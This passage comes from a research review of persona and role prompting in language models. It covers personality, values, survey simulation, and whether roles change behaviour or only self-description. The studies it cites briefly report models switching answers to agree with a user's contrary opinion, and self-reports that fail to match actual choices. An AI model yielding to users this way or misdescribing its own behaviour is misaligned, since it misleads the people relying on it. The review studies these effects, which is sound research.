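Models usually conveyed the role they were assigned. Happy characters sounded happy and occupations were recognisable, though models had trouble being consistently careless or antagonistic. When the role didn't specify a trait, models sometimes followed stereotypes. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad characters came across as more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted. When neither the role nor a stereotype determined a trait, models defaulted to a character who was happy, agreeable, conscientious and open, and in most models slightly left-wing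 and libertarian.

The study didn't compare its characters with real people, so it is unclear whether the introverted economist is a mistake. Under the character view, a role should imply traits it doesn't state, and a stereotype is one way it can do so. If economists are more introverted on average, introversion is a reasonable guess for an unknown economist, though wrong for many individual ones.

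In the open questions and conversations, assigned characteristics were not significantly more consistent than unassigned ones, so Reusens and colleagues advise caution about using roles in realistic tasks. However, they counted a neutral text as inconsistent, and a question about music gives a character little reason to mention politics. A model could follow its role in such an answer without showing it.

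### Naming a trait and naming a social group

A prompt that names a trait, such as "You are talkative", can already contain the answers. But a prompt that describes a 52-year-old Protestant who works in sales doesn't state how much confidence that person has in the United Nations. The model's answer has to be based on how such people tend to answer, which varies from person to person.

A model playing a character with a given trait can be judged against a target score, but one playing members of a group has to be judged against the distribution of answers in that group. If a model plays a hundred Protestant salespeople and gives the same answer every time, it is perfectly consistent but represents the group poorly, because real members' answers vary.

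In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested roles of this kind on the World Values Survey, a large international study of attitudes. They gave two small open models descriptions of about 2,350 real American respondents, using up to eight facts such as age, income, religion and occupation. They then compared the models' answers to 31 questions with the respondents' own.

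Llama-2-13B matched the real answer 37.0% of the time without a role and 36.6% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.1% and 39.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would score 27.3%. The largest shifts tended to be in small groups. For instance, Llama's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.2% among the 45 people with the least education, while it fell from 39.2% to 30.6% among people who had never had a job.

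Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so larger or newer models may do better. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model uses the description. Suppose 60% of Protestants and 55% of atheists choose the same option. That option is the best guess for both groups, so even a model that predicted both percentages exactly would give the same answer for each, and the role would not improve its accuracy.

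The facts may not predict much either. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite earlier research in which such facts explained only a small part of the variation in people's subjective judgments of text. Fitting an ordinary statistical model to the same eight facts would show how much accuracy could be gained from them.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested role-playing as the broadest possible group, people in general. Telling recent models to act as human participants while choosing what to learn had little effect on how humanlike their choices were, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro less repetitive than people are.

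### Defaults that persist across roles

In *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer two questionnaires about values and morality as each of 200 randomly generated people. The answers clustered on the same options whichever person a model was playing, which suggests that the roles had little influence on the values it expressed. In at least 90% of the roles, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed as strongly as the questionnaire allowed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do.

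That result would mean more with a human comparison, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge they lack. Real people of every age, income and religion may also condemn cruelty to animals. Many of the random people were also implausible, and a model may have little basis for predicting what such people would think. One was a farm owner or manager with the highest possible income and no schooling beyond early childhood, born in Macao and living in Italy.

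The researchers also found that three separate sets of 200 people produced nearly the same average scores, and took this as evidence of deep tendencies in the models. But averages over large random samples agree even when individuals differ greatly. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, an average over 200 people would typically be off by only about 0.07. The clustering of individual answers is better evidence of such tendencies.

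Models give up their defaults more readily when the prompt includes a rule about what to value. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two good things, such as whether to tell your sister-in-law about your brother's affair or protect him. They then added a rule that contradicted the model's original choice, for example that loyalty is more important than truth. The five models that followed these rules most often reversed 71.0% (GPT-4o) to 85.4% (Mistral-7B) of their choices.

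Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed 83.1% of its choices when the prompt stated which value to prefer, but at most 44.1% when it had to infer the preference from worked examples. Role prompts may have a similarly weaker effect when they describe a person and leave the model to work out what that person would value, as they often do.

Some strong defaults were easy to override. On dilemmas where models answered consistently, they preferred truth to loyalty 93% of the time, yet they followed a rule to prefer loyalty in nearly every case. They preferred the community to the individual only 72% of the time, but complied with a stated preference in only about 60% of those dilemmas. One reason may be that it is easier to tell which action is truthful than which one serves the community. Two language models wrote the dilemmas and decided which value each action represented, so some models that seemed to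 resist a rule could have classified the actions differently.

Newer models seem easier to direct. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), an explicit instruction made the requested value the model's top priority in all 20 tests (ten values each for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max), including values the models normally ranked low, such as power and hedonism. When ten models took the perspective of someone with a stake in the conflict, their answers moved in the expected direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

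These findings are compatible with the persistence that Lee and colleagues found. Being a divorced farm manager doesn't settle whether someone values fairness over loyalty, so the model's default can still determine the answer. An instruction to put loyalty first limits the default's influence much more.

Role-playing prompts also change a model's tone easily. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that prompts for a sarcastic or cold character greatly changed how DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models wrote during the first 33 turns of a conversation. A reader could mistake such a change for a full change of character when the underlying opinions are still the assistant's. Similarly, in *The Assistant Axis*, models given roles close to the assistant's usual work, such as lawyer, typically still introduced themselves as language models that could offer legal advice.

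### Which values need more than a prompt

Zhang and colleagues, whose repeated-run test compared mathematics with emoji, also compared prompts with further training as ways to change a model's values. They tested two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on ten values from a standard psychological theory. They counted a change as large enough if it exceeded a threshold based on typical differences between countries in the World Values Survey.

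They predicted from a first set of measurements that a prompt would be enough for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Two would need step-by-step reasoning, five would need training on examples or preferences, and one, Qwen's attitude to tradition, would not change even with training. They conclude that prompting is futile for the deeply rooted values.

Their own check on a second dataset doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A prompt alone shifted the value enough in 17 of the 20 combinations of value and model, including four of the five that supposedly needed training. Power, one of the supposedly rooted values, shifted enough in both models. The three exceptions were tradition in both models and security in Llama, so tradition is the best candidate for a default that a prompt can't shift, at least in small models.

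The measure also doesn't show whether answers follow the assigned role, because Zhang and colleagues counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. A prompt meant to raise a score could pass even if it lowered the score. A separate experiment with explicit targets gives better evidence. A prompt designed to raise Qwen's score for power to 0.85 moved it from 0.44 to exactly 0.85, even though power was on the list of values that needed training.

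### Whether simulated people keep their differences

Researchers who simulate a population need its members to differ in stable ways. If Gandalf cares more about tradition than Frodo does, that should still be true after each has chatted about chess. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having a model play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. In each role, the model held short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history and chess, then filled in a questionnaire about values.

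For each value, the researchers ranked the characters after each conversation and correlated the rankings from different topics. Of the 21 models, Mixtral-8x7B did best, with average correlations of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. In two studies of human development, the correlation was 0.57 for children tested two years apart and 0.66 for young adults tested eight years apart. The models were less consistent than people, although only the topic of a short chat had changed.

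Longer conversations made the characters less distinct. As the number of messages grew from 3 to 43, Mixtral's correlation for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed about as stable as before. A further analysis confirmed that the characters were drifting toward one shared profile, which can explain both results. A tester who followed only one character would have seen stable values and missed this convergence.

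Larger models have since improved. On the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which comes from the same researchers but uses a different set-up, Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.81 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 0.813. Mixtral scores only 0.281 on the leaderboard, so the higher scores probably don't reflect an easier test. Some newer models still score poorly, including phi-4 at 0.099.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a model's answers match the assigned roles. If three characters should score 1, 2 and 3 on tradition and a model always gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect but every score is two points too high.

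### What a role can cost

Role prompts don't make models better at factual questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions with open models from four families. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also reports that expert roles gave no consistent benefit to six models on graduate-level questions. Models given the wrong expertise sometimes declined to answer, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

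In the Wharton study, telling models to answer like a toddler made four of the six less accurate. This is successful role-playing, since a toddler shouldn't be able to answer graduate-level physics questions. But models often fail to lower their ability to fit a role. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) cites research in which models playing young children or struggling students remained too articulate and knowledgeable.

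The main drawback of simulating groups is caricature. Studies reviewed by Taday Morocho and colleagues found that models exaggerate stereotypical features and understate how much members of a group differ. More detail doesn't necessarily help. In one of these studies, language models wrote the characters, and the more attributes they added, the further the simulated populations moved from real election and survey results.

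### Testing what the prompt leaves out

Reusens and colleagues report that Shu and colleagues found that assigning a role lowered consistency overall but raised it on subjects relevant to the role. Most of the successes in this section also concern something the prompt stated. To show that a model follows a role beyond what the prompt states, a researcher needs outside answers to compare with the model's, and real people can supply them. For example, the model could read about a person's work and family, then answer questions about politics or religion that the same person has already answered.

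A model given a description of a person should answer more like that person than it does by default. Its answers should also be closer to that person's than the ones it gives when the description is of somebody else of the same age, occupation and religion, because otherwise they may reflect only the group.

Suppose a model's default answers differ from a person's own answers by 1.5 points on average. With a description of a similar stranger, the difference falls to 1.0, and with the person's own description it falls to 0.6. Information about the group would account for 0.5 points of the improvement, and details about the individual for another 0.4. If the stranger's description worked just as well as the person's own, the role would have produced a stereotype of the group, even if the answers were consistent.

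Suitable data may already exist. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe a project that built simulated people from interviews with 1,052 individuals and compared the simulated answers to survey questions with the individuals' own. For this purpose, researchers would have to remove everything in the interviews that touches on the survey questions. They would also need to survey the people twice, because no model can be expected to match a person's answers more closely than the person does when asked again.

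## Whether a role changes behaviour or only self-description

Most of the evidence on role prompts comes from models describing themselves. To test whether a role also changes behaviour, Li and colleagues had their nine models write responses to five everyday scenarios, one for each Big Five trait. In the agreeableness scenario, a housemate repaints your bedroom because she has paint left over, and the model describes how it would feel and what it would do. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b then rated how well each response fitted the trait, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings across the nine models.

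| Trait | No role | Descriptive paragraph | Reverse paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.33 | 4.94 | 1.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| Extraversion | 4.17 | 4.94 | 1.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 4.94 | 1.61 |
| Openness | 4.61 | 5.00 | 2.06 |

Without a role, the models already wrote like agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open people, so the descriptive paragraph could raise only neuroticism by much. The reverse paragraph lowered each of the other four traits by more than two points.

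The questionnaire may understate how much a role changes behaviour. Telling the models only that they were neurotic raised their average self-rating from 2.26 to 3.24, but it raised the rating of their scenario responses from 2.11 to 4.39. In the reverse conscientiousness role, GPT-4 probably rejected every questionnaire statement, but it wrote a scenario response that both raters gave a 1 for conscientiousness, as the role required.

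The two tests also disagree about some models when no role is assigned. Mixtral-8x7b averaged 2.14 for extraversion on the questionnaire, but its scenario response scored 4.0. (The paper's text gives 5, but its tables list that as the model's score with a role.) The scenario is about waiting for a friend at a party full of strangers. An assistant trained to be helpful may suggest introducing yourself because that is sensible advice, and the raters would count that as extraversion.

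One scenario per trait can't show whether a role would affect the model in other situations. The raters were two of the models under test, so each rated its own responses. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement), but they could share a bias. Their instructions described the trait, which makes it easy to reward a response for using words from the description. One response that scored 5 for openness mentions "my wide array of interests, from the artistic to the intellectual", and the benchmark defines open people as artistic, with wide interests.

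Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave models 2,250 descriptions of people and told them to write Facebook status updates as each person, aiming for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and over a million from each of several other models, including GPT-4o. The prompted personalities showed up in the posts. The study doesn't rely on a single scenario, but its prompt still told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description", and writing a post in character does that directly.

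### Two decisions that the role barely changed

Han and colleagues tested how roles affect models' decisions rather than their self-descriptions. They gave twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the role of either an "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" character or a "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" one. They wrote each role in three prompt styles from earlier research and varied the adjectives slightly.

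Researchers tested the agreeable role on conformity. A model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then received the same dilemma with a message from a user who gave the opposite answer and called it more ethical. The model counted as conforming if it switched its answer. They tested the disciplined role with a card game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card lost points and ended the game.

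To analyse the results, the researchers tried to tell from a model's score whether it had been playing the role. Their regression has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+\beta x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model had the role, $x$ is its score in standard deviations, and $a$ collects the constant and the controls. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95. Each extra standard deviation of agreeableness therefore multiplied the odds that the model was playing the agreeable role by about 52 ($e^{3.95}$). For conformity, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The p-value of 0.67 means that a coefficient at least this far from zero would appear about two-thirds of the time if the role had no effect.

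A large β shows that a score reveals the role clearly, which isn't the same as a large change in points. Suppose the scores with and without the role form two equally large bell curves of the same width, and the role shifts the average by $d$ of those widths (standard deviations). Then

$$\beta=d\sqrt{1+\frac{d^2}{4}}$$

On this assumption, 3.95 corresponds to a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations, and 0.03 corresponds to a shift of 0.03 standard deviations. The conversion is rough, partly because the self-report regression also included five other trait scores.

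Across the three prompt styles, the agreeable role's effect (β) ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 on self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 on conformity. The effect on conformity was significant in one style, so the role may have had a small effect on conformity, of about a third of a standard deviation. The disciplined role raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on behaviour in the card game in any style.

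#### Whether the tasks were fair

Neither task is a clean test of its trait. The role included both agreeableness and compassion. An agreeable person may give way to keep the peace, but a compassionate one may refuse to give up a compassionate answer.

The card game has a more serious problem. Han and colleagues expected self-regulation to reduce risk-taking, as it does in people, but their prompt told the model to maximise total points. A disciplined player with that goal should work out the best number of cards to turn over, which could be higher or lower than the default. Suppose 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 250. With $r$ cards left, turning over another is worthwhile if $10(r-1)$ is more than 250, so it is best to turn over six or seven. If a model normally turned over three, more discipline should make it take more risk.

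Some models may also be unable to do the calculation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, which Han and colleagues also tested, on a different risk game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. But even a link that weak should have been visible here. At that correlation, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations in agreeableness would raise conformity by about half a standard deviation, whereas the estimated shift in conformity was only 0.03. The comparison is loose because one set of standard deviations comes from models and the other from people, but the weakness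 of the human link probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Asking about the decision itself

The follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues used narrower self-reports. They asked eleven models, some newer than those in the first study, about the specific task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether a model's self-reports and behaviour changed together. The table shows the average correlations in a single conversation for the kind of question that best matched each task.

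| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Yielding to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on these tasks, even within one conversation, so the earlier negative result is partly due to the questionnaire. But the link with yielding disappeared when the self-report was no longer in context, which suggests that the questions or the models' own answers had influenced their behaviour. A fourth task tested for bias by having models sort words between social groups. The link there was stable but reversed, with models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias giving more stereotyped answers.

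The researchers then replaced the changes in settings with 30 character descriptions. Self-reports became more repeatable across conversations in 75% of the model-task combinations. But none of the nine models that lacked a reliable link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations gained one. The link weakened in the two models that had it, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

The characters may still have changed behaviour, because they could have altered both self-reports and behaviour without the two changes being correlated. Their descriptions varied in occupation, background and personality, but weren't written to specify how someone plays cards or responds to disagreement.

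*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, rather than changing the prompt. They steered the model while it either filled in a questionnaire or played a risk game. They built some patterns from descriptions of people, including thrill-seekers, and others from the model's own choices in a game.

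Steering with the patterns from descriptions clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and risk-taking in none of 40. Steering with the patterns from choices changed risk-taking in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. The methods ranked similarly when the researchers used prompts instead of steering.

This is the best evidence that a description of a character can change only how a model describes itself. However, the patterns built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so these small models may have no general risk preference that a description could change.

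### Roles that do change decisions

Roles had large effects on behaviour in other experiments from 2026. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it repeatedly chose one of nine places to look for food. More distant places offered larger rewards but carried a higher risk of a predator's attack, which lost the player points. Each role included an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The table covers the last 60 of the 120 trials that each simulated player completed alone.

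| Role | Average place (1–9) | Spread between players | Trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | 0.70 | 23.8% |
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 0.88 | 14.5% |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 0.52 | 26.6% |
| Risky | 7.18 | 0.60 | 58.1% |

The risky and risk-averse players still differed by about four places on a nine-place scale long after the game began. But the roles didn't always make players more alike, as the risk-averse players varied more than those with no role. Okada and colleagues selected these three roles from eight because they produced well-separated choices, so the gap shows how much a role can change behaviour, and a typical role may change it less.

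Pham and colleagues used a game in which two to five companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses between safe development and faster, unsafe development that increases its chance of losing everything if it wins. The role gave the company's executive one of six levels of risk appetite. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as the effect of a strong instruction about how to play rather than evidence of a stable preference.

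The difference is more likely to come from how directly the role bears on the decision than from the numerical task or the model's ability. Loving risk makes an executive's choice between safe and unsafe development obvious, but being disciplined doesn't imply a particular number of cards. Both games involve numbers and payoffs, so a numerical task doesn't by itself prevent a role from having an effect. Llama 3.3 70B was also among the twelve models in the experiments by Han and colleagues, which makes the model's ability a less obvious explanation.

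The ADHD characters discussed earlier also fit this explanation. According to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), their symptoms faded in free conversation but hardly at all in scripted conversations with prompts relevant to the role. In the experiments by Gilg and colleagues, the roles that changed which tasks a model chose also included an evil character and a mathematician, and it is easy to guess which tasks each would prefer.

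The steering results are harder to fit in, because a thrill-seeker should also have an obvious choice in a risk game. Describing someone who likes risk may affect behaviour less than stating an intention to take risks in the task. Or models of 7 or 8 billion parameters may be too small to connect the description to the choice. Testing both kinds of role on both sizes of model in the same game would separate these explanations.

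### When the model has to work out what a role implies

Descriptions of simulated people usually give facts about their lives, not their intentions, so a model has to infer what those facts mean for the task. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared how models predict different kinds of people will behave with how the models behave when playing them.

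The researchers used the Trust Game, in which the first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player chooses how much to return. They asked three models how each of nine attributes, such as age or education, would affect trust or the amount sent. Then the models played the first player as 50 different characters. A rank correlation of 1 means the order of the groups in the game matched the order the model had predicted.

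When the researchers included the rules of the game in their questions about trust, the median correlation across the nine attributes was 0.40 for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B. Without the rules, the medians were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.49, so explaining the game didn't help. In all three models, the match was perfect for openness, but the predictions about education were in the wrong direction.

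Some of the mismatch may be due to chance. With only 50 characters, some groups are small, and if an attribute has little effect on the amount sent, the order of the group averages is mostly noise.

The researchers also put a set of beliefs into the role prompt before the game. In the last two rows of the table, the correlation is with the altered beliefs, because the model was supposed to follow those.

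| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| The model's own, heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the two Llama models of their own beliefs made their behaviour match those beliefs, but the same reminder removed the match in Gemma. Imposing different beliefs mostly made the match worse. Researchers who want to simulate a population that differs from the one a model would expect may therefore find that stating the difference in the prompt is not enough.

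In a longer version of the game, the models predicted how much they would send in each of six rounds while playing a character. Their errors mostly grew as they predicted further ahead. All three models are now old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering may apply their beliefs more consistently.

### An experiment that would separate words from actions

The existing studies differ in more than one way. Li and colleagues used long descriptions and writing tasks, while Han and colleagues used a few adjectives and tasks with one-word or one-number answers. A better experiment would keep the role and the decision the same, and change only whether the model writes about the decision or makes it.

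The card game could test this. In one conversation, the model writes a scene in which its character plays the game, including how many cards the character turns over. In a separate conversation, the model plays the game in the same role, and a program records how many cards it turns over. Suppose the model turns over six cards when it has no role. The table shows two possible results for a reckless character.

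| Result | Cards in the scene | Cards in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The role affects only the writing | 20 | 6 |
| The role also affects the decision | 20 | 20 |

The role should describe the person through events, such as selling a house to open a restaurant, and avoid words like "bold" or "risk", which may work as instructions. A second group should receive an explicit instruction to take risks. If that didn't change the number of cards, the game would be a poor test. A third group should read an equally long text that describes nobody.

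The experiment also needs more than one game, including some where the riskier choice is the smaller number. In the steering study, direct instructions about the task seemed at first to change both self-reports and behaviour. But when the researchers removed the part of the pattern that reflected surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

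Researchers should also vary the story around the game. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) examines whether behaviour produced by a role carries over between settings. The story can matter even without a role. When Pham and colleagues retold their AI race in different settings with the same rules, the share of unsafe choices differed from the plain version's by up to 34 percentage points. Before play begins, researchers should check that each model can follow the rules and calculate the payoffs.

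At least one task should measure the quality of the work, because what affects a model's choices may not affect its effort, as Zhou and Ackerman found with prizes. For example, a model playing a conscientious character could check a long spreadsheet for errors while a program counts how many it finds. If the role made the model call itself thorough but it missed as many errors as before, the role would have changed only its self-description. The model should be able to find every error if it is careful enough, since a role can't give it an ability it lacks.
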